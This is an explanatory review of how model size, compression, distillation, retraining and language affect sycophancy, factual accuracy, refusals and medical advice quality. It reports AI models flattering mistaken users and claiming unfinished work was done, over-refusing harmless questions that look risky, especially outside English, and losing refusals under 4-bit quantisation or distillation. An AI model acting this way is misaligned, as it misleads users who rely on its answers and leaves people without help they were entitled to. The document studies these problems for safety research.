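Refusing harmful requests is only one part of alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. An aligned model should also be honest, protect private information and tell users when they are wrong. These qualities don't all change the same way as models get larger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed earlier studies and found that larger models are often better at judging how likely they are to be right, but also often more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

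Canale proposes measuring each fault separately with the formula B = aN^α, where N is the model's size, B is the effort needed to bring the fault below a fixed limit, and a is a constant. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. In a pilot with Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for giving false answers and 0.48 for expressing risky preferences. By these estimates, a model 100 times as large would need about 0.8 times as much computation to correct false answers and 9 times as much to correct risky preferences. The estimate for sycophancy was too uncertain to use. The pilot covered only one model family and one training method per fault, but its results suggest that the relation between model size and alignment effort differs from fault to fault.

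In Google's Gemini models, sycophancy depended on the generation as well as the tier. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the cheaper 2.5 Flash, with scores of 1.94 and 1.71. In the next generation, Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash, with scores of 1.46 and 1.53, and both were less sycophantic than either of the older models.

More capable models may also be little better at avoiding subtler harms. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's circumstances, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models, from 3 to 671 billion parameters, on planning tasks for robots. The share of workable plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent, while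 a measure of safety awareness ranged only from 37.6 to 56.9 percent. Larger models produced more safe plans mainly because more of their plans worked.

Small size seems to hurt factual accuracy most. In tests by Deniz and colleagues, Gemma 3 1B refused harmful requests more reliably than the 27-billion-parameter version did, but it gave wrong answers to 53.6 percent of factual questions, compared with 14.4 percent for the larger model.

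## How reliable are cheaper models for everyday advice and in low-resource languages?

Most people who consult a chatbot never ask it for anything dangerous. They are more likely to be harmed by acting on a wrong answer about an illness, a loan or a pesticide, or on one that confirms a mistaken belief. A model's size affects these risks more than it affects whether the model refuses harmful requests. Small models usually know less than larger ones from the same family, and the gap is wider in some African languages. But the cheaper commercial models can perform nearly as well as the flagships, and in a Kenyan study, expert raters scored even a lightweight open model well above local clinicians on most qualities.

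### Wrong answers in English

In 2025 OpenAI measured how often its GPT-5 reasoning models made false claims in long factual answers. Assuming the bars in its chart are in order of model size, the full and mini models without web access each got 3.7 percent of their claims wrong on the hardest of three tests, and nano, the smallest, got 7.8 percent wrong. With web search, the rates fell to 1.0, 1.0 and 2.1 percent, so nano with search had a lower error rate than the full model without it. Someone who runs a small model offline on a phone has neither a larger model nor web search to reduce errors.

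Anthropic asked its models factual questions on 41 subjects without letting them look anything up, and marked each answer right, wrong or declined. Its mid-priced model, Sonnet 5.5, got more questions right than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong. Anthropic also weighed right answers against wrong ones, which penalises guessing. On that measure, Sonnet 5.5 scored better than Sonnet 5 but worse than every other Claude model in the test. For example, if each wrong answer cancels a right one, a model with 70 right and 30 wrong scores 40, while a more cautious one with 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 declined scores 50. Someone who can't check the answers is probably better off with the cautious model.

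For medical advice, the most widely used test is HealthBench, in which a model responds to realistic health conversations and an AI judge marks the responses against criteria written by doctors. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores for two open models that differ mainly in size:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.6 | 42.5 |
| HealthBench Hard (the most difficult conversations) | 30.0 | 10.8 |
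| HealthBench Consensus (points on which several doctors agreed) | 89.9 | 82.6 |

The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, did fairly well on the points that doctors agreed on and poorly on difficult cases. Letting it reason for longer hardly helped, and at its highest reasoning setting it still scored about ten points lower than the larger model at its lowest. But it did slightly better than o1, a much larger OpenAI model from the year before, so a person who moves from an old flagship to a new small model may get answers that are no worse.

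*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models on a wide range of medical tests and ranked them by win rate, which is roughly how often a model beats the others. The average win rate rose steadily with size, from 0.37 for the tiniest models to 0.55 for the largest open ones, and commercial models averaged 0.65. Larger models had the greatest advantage on questions of moderate difficulty. On an easy test of medical codes, large models averaged 94.5 percent and tiny ones 41.4 percent, while on the hardest test all models did badly. Smaller models were also more likely to change their answer when the researchers reordered the options, which suggests that some of their correct answers were lucky.

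A 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, however, beat the average model in the next size class, and models with extra medical training usually beat the general models they came from. Quantisation had little effect on scores at 8 bits per parameter but consistently lowered them at 4 bits. People often choose the 4-bit version to fit a model onto a cheap phone, so published scores for the full version may overstate how well their version performs.

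With medical training, a model small enough to run on a phone can give better answers to health questions than one many times its size. *MedPsy* (2026) describes two medical models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, that both beat Google's medical model MedGemma 27B on HealthBench. Three different AI judges produced the same ranking, though these are the developers' own results.

HealthBench can favor longer answers, because they have more chances to satisfy its criteria. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives KMed, an open medical model with 31 billion parameters, a score of 41.9 on HealthBench Hard, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at just over 38 each. After an adjustment for length, KMed fell to 25.3 and Opus to 32.0, while Sol rose to 41.2. KMed's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and Sol's about 1,700. On a newer test based on professional use, with the same kind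 of adjustment, Google's general-purpose Gemma 4 31B scored 34.2 and Sol 59.1. So a well-trained open model may outscore a commercial flagship partly by writing more, which is a drawback for people who read on a small screen or pay for each text message.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

A parent who has already decided that a child's fever is malaria may mention that belief in the question. A sycophantic model will then explain how to treat malaria. More capable models are not reliably better at avoiding this. The results for Google's Gemini models were mixed, and so are Anthropic's.

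Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model look for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery, agreeing too readily and claiming unfinished work was done. Opus 5.5 did better than the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 on most of these. In a separate test of whether user pressure can make a model say something it believes is false, Sonnet 5.5 held out more often than Opus 5.5, and the older Sonnet 5 did better than both.

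Very small models look weaker. Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, tested 13 models on health questions in 15 languages. In the sycophancy test, a user stated a false medical belief, sometimes while posing as an expert. The researchers then compared the model's answer, *r*, with two reference answers, one that corrected the user (*c*) and one that went along with the mistake (*m*). The score was

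sim(*r*, *c*) − sim(*r*, *m*),

where sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A higher score means the model stayed closer to the facts.

In eight languages with plenty of digital text, including English, Hindi and Arabic, Qwen2 1.5B scored 0.008 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.020, while three models with 32 billion parameters or more scored between 0.054 and 0.060. In Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali, none of the three small models scored above 0.008, compared with 0.024 for the cheap commercial model GPT-4o-mini and 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. All these scores are tiny, and the measure is crude. A garbled answer that resembles neither reference would also score close to zero, so the small models may have been confused rather than flattering. In either case, the parent would not hear that the diagnosis was wrong.

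### A randomised trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice changes what happens to patients, which benchmarks can't show. The trial took place at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, the Nairobi chain that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' decisions. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see most of the patients, typed their notes into the usual record system. GPT-4o read the notes of 52 randomly chosen officers and showed them a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The other 51 worked without it. More than 9,000 patients took part between April and July 2025.

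The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial rules out a large benefit in these clinics, but not a small one. It had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was a large improvement to expect from a chain that already audited its clinicians regularly.

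AI did improve clinical officers' written decisions, raising their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan by about 70 percent. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, an earlier study of about 40,000 visits at the same chain, also found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A trial that follows patients for two weeks might easily miss the benefit of such a diagnosis.

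The tool also made mistakes. Doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2 percent of them. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier review of 1,469 visits to the same chain in 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice. That review found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4 percent of the answers and potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent. Some errors came from misunderstanding the local context. GPT-4o read "FGC", a note that the patient was in fair general condition, as female genital circumcision, and it flagged an oxygen reading that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

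Reviewers found a safety concern in the clinicians' own first notes in 37 percent of the visits, most often an unsuitable medicine. That is nearly five times the rate of harmful AI advice, although the comparison is loose because reviewers counted gaps in a clinician's notes as well as active mistakes. More worryingly, clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of 115 cases (58 percent). The advice led them to reduce a risk in their own notes in only 118 of 547 cases (22 percent). The reviewers found no patient who came to harm as a result, but trained professionals clearly didn't catch all the bad advice, and a text-message service that answers patients directly has no clinician to check it.

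Penda used GPT-4o, which had been OpenAI's flagship, so these results don't show how well a small model would do. GPT-4o cost Penda about four cents per patient, and clinical officers who used it spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. At those prices, a clinic has little reason to accept a weaker model to save money, although it may still want one that works when the internet connection fails.

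### Better than the local alternative?

A wrong answer from a cheap model is serious if the user would otherwise have seen a good doctor, but less so if they would have guessed. Two studies compared AI advice with the advice a health worker could realistically get from a local colleague.

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Local doctors, nurses and five AI models answered them, and experts scored about 500 sets of answers on 11 qualities, including accuracy and potential harm, with a maximum score of 5. In English, Google's cheaper Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53 and OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o3-mini 4.49. DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.16, and Meditron, an open medical model with 70 billion parameters, came last of the five with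 3.99. All five scored higher than the clinicians. The two cheaper commercial models did about as well as GPT-4o, though o3-mini was more likely to leave out something important.

Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, did much the same in Kenya with 507 cases written by nurses. They included MedGemma as a lightweight open model that a clinic could run on modest hardware. Kenyan doctors scored 2.86 for following medical guidelines, and all five models scored at least 4.25. On likelihood of harm, where a higher score means harm is less likely, the doctors scored 3.68 and all the models at least 4.54. There is no sign in these ratings that a poor clinic would endanger patients by choosing MedGemma over a more expensive model for written questions in English.

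Both comparisons are probably biased in the models' favour. The clinicians wrote much shorter answers, and Rutunda and colleagues note that raters seemed to prefer the models' thorough, well-organised ones. More than half of the Kenyan doctors had less than a year's experience, and they wrote by hand at a workshop, whereas the researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya. The health workers and nurses had also been trained on what to include in their cases and wrote them carefully. A parent typing a few words into a phone will leave out facts a doctor would ask about.

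The studies also left out people who have nobody to ask. Their alternative is no advice, so a mostly correct model is often an improvement, except when a wrong but reassuring answer stops someone from making a long journey to a clinic.

### Accuracy in African and South Asian languages

OpenAI tested the two gpt-oss models on a professionally translated multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

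| Language | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (original exam) | 90.0% | 85.3% | 4.7 |
| French | 84.6% | 80.2% | 4.4 |
| Hindi | 82.2% | 78.8% | 3.4 |
| Bengali | 80.9% | 77.1% | 3.8 |
| Swahili | 72.3% | 60.7% | 11.6 |
| Yoruba | 62.4% | 50.1% | 12.3 |

*Scores at the highest reasoning setting, from OpenAI's model card.*

Compared with its score in English, the smaller model lost slightly less than the larger one in the two big South Asian languages, but much more in the two African ones. Language also mattered more than size. The small model in Hindi beat the large model in Swahili, so someone choosing a service for Tanzania would learn little from a good result in India. (South Asia also has languages with far less digital text than Hindi, such as Nepali.)

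The same pattern is starker in arithmetic. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) reports results for primary-school word problems, which resemble the calculations for a medicine dose or the interest on a loan. In English, gpt-oss-20b solved 95.6 percent and gpt-oss-120b 96.4 percent, so an English speaker would barely notice the difference. In Swahili they solved 74.6 and 84.7 percent, and in Yoruba 52.0 and 76.2 percent. When the researchers changed the names and numbers and added an irrelevant detail, the smaller model's score in Yoruba fell to 30.2 percent and the larger model's to 59.6 percent.

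Gemma 3 comes in sizes that would fit on a phone. The 4-billion-parameter version solved 59.7 percent of the original math problems in Swahili but only 7.7 percent in Yoruba. The 27-billion-parameter version solved 44.4 percent in Yoruba.

Quality dropped much less in open-ended health advice from stronger models. When Rutunda and colleagues put 105 of their questions to the models in Kinyarwanda, the average rating dropped by only 0.15 points for four of the five. Meditron's answers were unusable, despite its 70 billion parameters. Answers in Kinyarwanda cost about a quarter more because the models split its words into more tokens, but each still cost less than half a US cent.

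*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) translated 30 HealthBench conversations into five languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.68 in Swahili and 0.54 in Yoruba, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.66 and 0.61. GPT-5.5 graded the English answers and medical experts graded the others, so the English scores, which were the lowest for both models, don't show that the models give worse advice in English. Only the Swahili and Yoruba scores can reasonably be compared, and 30 conversations is a small sample.

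### How safety training in English carries over

If nearly all the examples used in safety tuning are in English, the model has to apply what it learned from them to a question in Hausa. It often can, because models represent a sentence and its translation in partly similar ways, but this depends on the model understanding the question. If it misreads a word, it may miss the danger and answer without the caution it learned in English. Even a model that understands the question may have seen too little Hausa to word a careful warning or say that it is unsure.

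*OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (2025) describes a user asking gpt-oss-20b in Hausa about the health benefits of *fiya-fiya*, a local name for an insecticide. The model replied that the word meant the leaves of the moringa tree, which people eat. When asked about a conflict supposedly caused by bad breath, it accepted the premise and gave a false history of the conflict. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often such errors happen. Huawei's researchers ranked the same model the safest of 32 at withstanding attempts to extract harmful answers, but that resistance does little to protect a user when the model mistakes an insecticide for food.

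A model can reduce the harm from wrong answers by declining questions when it is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues told their models to do this for health questions, then measured how often each one declined instead of giving a wrong answer. The table compares a middle group of languages (Bengali, Russian and Vietnamese) with a low-resource group (Hausa, Nepali, Somali and Swahili).

| Model | Middle group | Low-resource group | Drop in points |
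|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 71.3% | 60.5% | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.0% | 63.0% | 11.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 90.7% | 24.5% | 66.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.0% | 65.5% | 6.5 |
| QwQ 32B | 92.7% | 85.8% | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.7% | 84.0% | 6.7 |

*Honesty rates from Ghosh and colleagues.*

Every model did worse in the low-resource group, and the three small ones, at the top of the table, declined the most. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was as honest as DeepSeek-R1 in the middle group, but its honesty fell sharply in the low-resource group. Testing it in Bengali would not have shown a developer how it would behave in Hausa. Size doesn't explain everything, since Qwen3 32B was barely more honest than Llama 3.2 3B. Models with extra medical training did worst in the middle group, at around 40 percent. They were older than the medical models that did well on HealthBench, but their results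 are a reason to check whether medical training has also taught a model to answer when it should decline.

### Who pays more for safety?

Safety training can also make a model less useful, and this effect may differ between languages. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured it in *Who Pays More for Safety?* by comparing four open models with copies altered to remove most of their tendency to refuse. They gave each pair 300 harmless questions that look risky, such as how to "kill" a computer program, in English, Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful.

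The safety cost in a language *L* is the probability that the judge prefers the altered copy's answer:

Cost(*L*) = P(altered copy preferred | *L*).

Subtracting the decline in performance in English from the decline in the other language gives the extra decline for speakers of that language. Comparing a model with its own copy makes sense because a model that writes poor Thai will do so in both versions.

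| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five languages | Extra cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

*Calculated from Yoon and colleagues' results.*

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the cost is consistently higher for people who don't use English, but their results support this for only two of the four models. For Llama there was almost no difference, and for Qwen3 the cost was higher in English. They attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training that failed to take effect in other languages. That may be part of the explanation, but Qwen3 gave harmful answers to harmful requests no more often in Thai than in English (6.7 percent in both), and less often in Chinese (3.5 percent).

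The word "cost" can also mislead, because a figure below 50 percent means that the judge preferred the safety-trained model overall. It preferred Gemma's safety-trained version in every language, though by a much smaller margin outside English.

The extra loss for Gemma and Qwen 2.5 does seem to be real. It shrank but persisted, at 13.3 and 8.0 points respectively, when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. On ordinary questions that don't look risky, it fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and vanished for Qwen 2.5, which suggests that most of it comes from caution around sensitive subjects. Some of that caution takes the form of refusals. On the hardest set of harmless questions, Gemma refused 22 percent of them in English, 46 percent in Arabic and 53 percent in Vietnamese. On the easier sets it seldom refused, but its answers outside English contained less practical detail,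 and users would have no way of noticing that English speakers got fuller ones.

Protection against harmful requests can also be weaker outside English. Llama gave harmful answers to 7.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 15.2 percent in Arabic and 16.2 percent in Vietnamese. In Thai, which Llama officially supports, the rate was 8.9 percent. The other three models stayed between about 3 and 10 percent in every language, so protection does not have to be weaker outside English.

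The smallest model in the main comparison has 27 billion parameters. Yoon and colleagues left out smaller models because they follow instructions poorly in languages other than English, and this would have made differences in helpfulness hard to interpret. The reason is sound, but the study therefore omits the models that someone with a cheap phone is most likely to run. It also included no African or South Asian language. As a result, it does not measure how much safety someone loses by asking a small model a question in Hausa or Nepali.

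A side experiment came somewhat closer. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3 8B on the same multilingual instructions, then gave one 20,000 safety examples in English and the other 20,000 ordinary examples in several languages. The loss from safety training was 57.9 percent in English and between 39.5 and 43.8 percent in Arabic, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. The researchers think the English safety examples made the model more cautious in English and had much less effect in other languages. They dropped Korean because both versions often wrote gibberish in it, which supports their reason for leaving small models out of the main test.

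### How the two penalties combine

Suppose a farmer in northern Nigeria asks an advice service 20 questions in a season, about pesticides, prices and a loan. The rates here are invented. In English, a large model gets 4 percent of such questions wrong and a small one 10 percent. Asking in Hausa doubles the large model's error rate to 8 percent and triples the small model's to 30 percent, because the small model has learned less Hausa. The farmer can then expect this many wrong answers in a season:

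| | In English | In Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Small model | 2.0 | 6.0 |

Compared with the large model in English, switching only to the small model adds 1.2 wrong answers, and switching only to Hausa adds 0.8. If these increases simply added up, the farmer would get 2.8 wrong answers. The other 3.2 arise only when a small model is used in a low-resource language, so testing small models in English and large models in Hausa would miss more than half of the wrong answers.

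Whether the farmer should use the small model depends on who else can help. The model is a better adviser than a neighbour who would get eight of the 20 questions wrong, but a worse one than a government farm adviser who would get three wrong. Some errors also do far more harm than others, since a wrong market price may waste a day but a wrong pesticide dose may destroy a crop. Moving this farmer to the large model would prevent 4.4 wrong answers a season, compared with 1.2 for a farmer who asks the same questions in English.

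## Why does safety weaken in smaller models, and what does repair cost?

Distillation, compression and later retraining can each weaken a model's refusals without making its ordinary answers worse. Small models probably go through these processes more often than large ones, but large models can lose safety in the same way.

### Distillation without safety examples

A developer who distils a large teacher model into a smaller student usually picks questions that teach a skill, such as mathematics or following instructions. If none of the questions is harmful, the teacher's answers contain no refusals for the student to copy. A student that could already refuse may also get worse at it, because the new training changes some of the parameters its refusals depend on.

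In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in three small models. They trained each one on about 15,000 harmless instructions, with a larger model from the same family as its teacher. For comparison, they also trained each small model on the same examples without a teacher. They used both a chat format, with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and plain text without the markers. The table shows each model's harmful-answer rates on the test where chat-format distillation weakened its safety most.

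| Model and test | Original | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain text | Retrained without teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% | 22.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

On the other three tests, chat-format distillation raised the rates by roughly 2 to 8 points.

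Plain text did much less damage to Gemma and almost none to Qwen, but the models learned less from it. Gemma's score for ordinary answers rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the chat format but only to 23.6 with plain text, so a developer who chose plain text to protect refusals would give up most of the benefit of distillation. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but their figures suggest that it comes from the student's and teacher's formats together. Gemma's rate stayed below 19 percent when only one of them used the chat format and passed 50 percent when both did.

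Li and colleagues found the sharpest of these losses in the models that DeepSeek distilled from its flagship R1. Across five tests, these models were consistently less safe than the ones they were built from. In one adversarial condition, the rate of unsafe answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rose from 7.9 percent before distillation to 58.6 percent after it. The model's size didn't change, so the training recipe caused the loss.

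Two other distilled models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, became safer in the same condition, so distillation doesn't have to weaken safety. Li and colleagues argue that developers should treat safety as an explicit goal at this stage and monitor the share of training examples devoted to it.

### Compression

Quantisation to 4 bits rounds every parameter to one of sixteen values, so nearly all of them shift slightly. This leaves most ordinary answers intact, but refusals are more fragile. The first few words of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses, so a slight change to them can lead to a completely different answer.

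Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared compressed copies of three models, each with 3 or 4 billion parameters, with the originals. None of the 8-bit copies differed significantly in how often it gave harmful answers. The 4-bit copies went three different ways:

- Qwen 2.5 3B became less safe. In a stress test of its refusals, its harmful-answer rate rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent.
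- Llama 3.2 3B became more cautious. It fulfilled 34.8 percent of disguised harmful requests, down from 45.0 percent, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.
- Qwen3 4B showed no significant change.

Kaya then altered the first two models' parameters by the same amount, but in random patterns. The effects averaged close to zero, which means the earlier changes in behavior came from the particular pattern of rounding errors. Another program made 4-bit copies of the two models with a different pattern of errors, and those copies behaved much like the originals.

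Other 4-bit copies have lost far more. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) audited 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven were 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two widely used methods that use sample text to help choose the rounded values. In seven of the eleven, the refusal rate fell by between 12 and 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary text held steady or improved, so checking quality alone would not have caught the loss. In GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, refusal rates moved by less than three points at 8, 6 and 5 bits and at the 4-bit setting tested.

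The two audits got different results for Llama 3.2 3B. The refusal rate fell 23 points in Kadadekar's AWQ copy but did not change significantly in Kaya's. The audits used different software and different harmful requests, and either could explain the difference. Someone choosing a download can learn very little about safety from the label "4-bit AWQ", and the only reliable check is to test that copy against the original.

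Testing a compressed model only in English may miss safety losses in other languages. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) compressed Qwen 2.5 7B with GPTQ and gave it harmful requests in three languages. Its share of safe answers stayed at 87 percent in English but fell from 81 to 74 percent in Korean and from 81 to 72 percent in Arabic. Some of that drop may come from nonsensical answers, which the researchers did not count as safe. Models compressed with two 8-bit methods stayed close to the original in all three languages.

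The risks grow below 4 bits. Kadadekar found that refusal rates changed by as much as 16 points in 2-bit copies. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that at 3 bits, models gave biased answers to 6 to 21 percent of the test items they had previously handled without bias, and standard quality measures did not reveal the change. Pruning may be riskier than quantisation, according to a 2024 comparison that Al Hakim and colleagues cite.

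The simplest repair is to compress less. An 8-bit copy of a 3-billion-parameter model takes up about 3 gigabytes, compared with 1.5 for a 4-bit copy. The extra memory is an obstacle on a cheap phone but not on most laptops. Al Hakim and colleagues propose keeping only the parameters most important for safety and fairness at full precision. This made AWQ copies of all three models they tested safer in Korean and Arabic, often safer than the originals. But in the main experiment they kept 60 percent of the parameters at 16 bits, for an average of 11.2 bits per parameter. At that average, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 9.8 gigabytes instead of 3.5, losing most of the memory saved by compression. They also tried keeping only 20 percent at 16 bits, which would reduce the same model to about 5.6 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 8B compressed this way still gave fewer harmful answers than the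 original, but they tested it only in English.

### Retraining for a local task

Retraining a model for a local task such as farming advice can weaken its refusals even if none of the training examples are harmful. In the table above, retraining Gemma on harmless instructions without a teacher model raised its harmful-answer rate from 16 to 53 percent, slightly more than distillation did.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) separates the effect of new material on safety from the effect of retraining itself. The researchers retrained models on new answers and, in a separate experiment, used the same procedure on answers the models had written themselves, which taught them nothing new. The models were slightly safer after one pass through their own answers, but after enough further training they were slightly less safe than at the start. Training on new answers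 reduced safety far more, so the content or format of those answers seems to be the main cause.

This is awkward for local developers, because they retrain models specifically to add new material. They can't avoid the risk by choosing gentler training settings, so they have to test the model again afterwards, ideally in the language its users will write in.

### Limited capacity to judge unclear requests

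Some requests are hard to classify. Someone who asks which household chemicals are most poisonous may be a worried parent or someone planning to poison a person, and the model has to work out which from the wording and context. A small model might have too little capacity to do this well, however carefully its developer trained it.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, tested three models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. The models answered 2 to 5 percent of plainly harmful requests, but 33 to 47 percent of harmful requests whose purpose was disguised. The researchers didn't test a large model on the same requests, so these figures don't show how much of the weakness is due to size.

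Their search for a good teacher model is better evidence of a capacity limit. They compared teachers of different kinds and sizes for training the 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about whether a request was safe. Smaller reasoning models taught it more effectively than larger ones, probably because it couldn't follow the larger models' more complex reasoning. But a 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak and sometimes gave harmful answers itself, so the researchers chose one with 14 billion. The comparison involved only one student and 250 test requests, so the best teacher size may differ for other models.

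Training the same small model with that teacher and the full training method cut its harmful-answer rate on disguised requests from 42.8 to 6.9 percent. The model's size may still impose some limit, but most of its original weakness came from a lack of suitable training.

### When copied refusals backfire

Training a small model on a safer model's responses to harmful requests, an obvious way to repair its safety, can make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 such requests in ten languages. All three gave more harmful answers afterwards. Gemma 2 2B's rate of harmful answers rose the most, from 5.0 to 21.6 percent overall and from 7.2 to 25.3 percent in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Qwen3 8B's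 rate rose from 5.7 to 8.3 percent, and Llama 3 8B's rose by 1.4 points, which could be chance. The training also lowered the models' scores on a mathematics test by about 5 to 8 points.

The researchers suspect that the borderline examples, about a third of o1-mini's responses, caused the damage. In these, o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. The student models may have learned to discuss such subjects without learning where to stop. Removing these examples reduced or reversed the damage, but the models still did worse at mathematics.

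Shi and colleagues also trained small models on refusals, and theirs became safer. The effect of this kind of repair therefore depends on the examples and the model, and a team that trains its model on copied refusals without testing the result may make it less safe.

### Reasoning only when a request looks risky

A model usually judges unclear requests better if it writes out its reasoning first, but doing this before every answer is slow on cheap hardware. Shi and colleagues' method, EASE, trains a small model to reason only about the requests that need it.

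In the first stage, the researchers give the teacher harmful requests and a written safety policy, and it explains how to respond to each request. They discard any harmful answers and train the small model on the rest, leaving out the policy so that the model learns to apply it without being shown it. After this stage, the model reasons about every request, including harmless ones. In the second stage, the researchers identify the kinds of disguised request that the original small model failed to refuse. They train the new model to reason about those and to respond directly to ordinary tasks and plainly harmful requests. The finished models used reasoning on 78 to 81 percent of one set of disguised requests and on none of the ordinary tasks.

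According to the paper's abstract, EASE cut harmful answers by "up to 17%" compared with simple refusal training. That figure is a difference in percentage points. The largest drop was for Llama 3.2 3B on malicious requests from real conversations, from 26.1 to 8.4 percent, a relative cut of about two-thirds. The abstract also gives a relative reduction in computation of up to 90 percent compared with reasoning about every request. This comes from a test of common sense, where the average answer shrank from 317 tokens to 31. On disguised harmful requests, where the model still had to reason most of the time, the reduction was between 32 and 48 percent.

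These results may make EASE look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers used the same automated judge to filter the training examples and to score the finished models. Their tests of ordinary ability covered general knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. They did not include legitimate questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about an overdose, even though a more cautious model is most likely to refuse these.

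An invented example shows why selective reasoning matters on a phone. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 200 tokens and safety reasoning adds 300. If the model reasons about a share *p* of requests, the average length is

200 + 300*p*.

Safety reasoning on every request brings the average output to 500 tokens, while reasoning on only 5 percent of requests brings it to 215. On a phone that produces 10 tokens a second, the average wait would be 50 seconds in the first case and 21.5 in the second, compared with 20 seconds without safety reasoning. The saving depends on the model correctly classifying harmless requests. If it misclassified so many as suspicious that it reasoned about 40 percent of all requests, the average would rise to 320 tokens.

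### Training without human labels

Human judgements are another major expense in safety tuning. Self-MOA, a method from Samsung's research institute in Bangalore, replaces them with automated ones. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Software writes requests aimed at a model's weaknesses, and the model answers each one several times. Other models score the answers for safety and helpfulness, and the software turns pairs of better and worse answers into training examples. As the model improves, the software writes new requests aimed at the weaknesses that remain.

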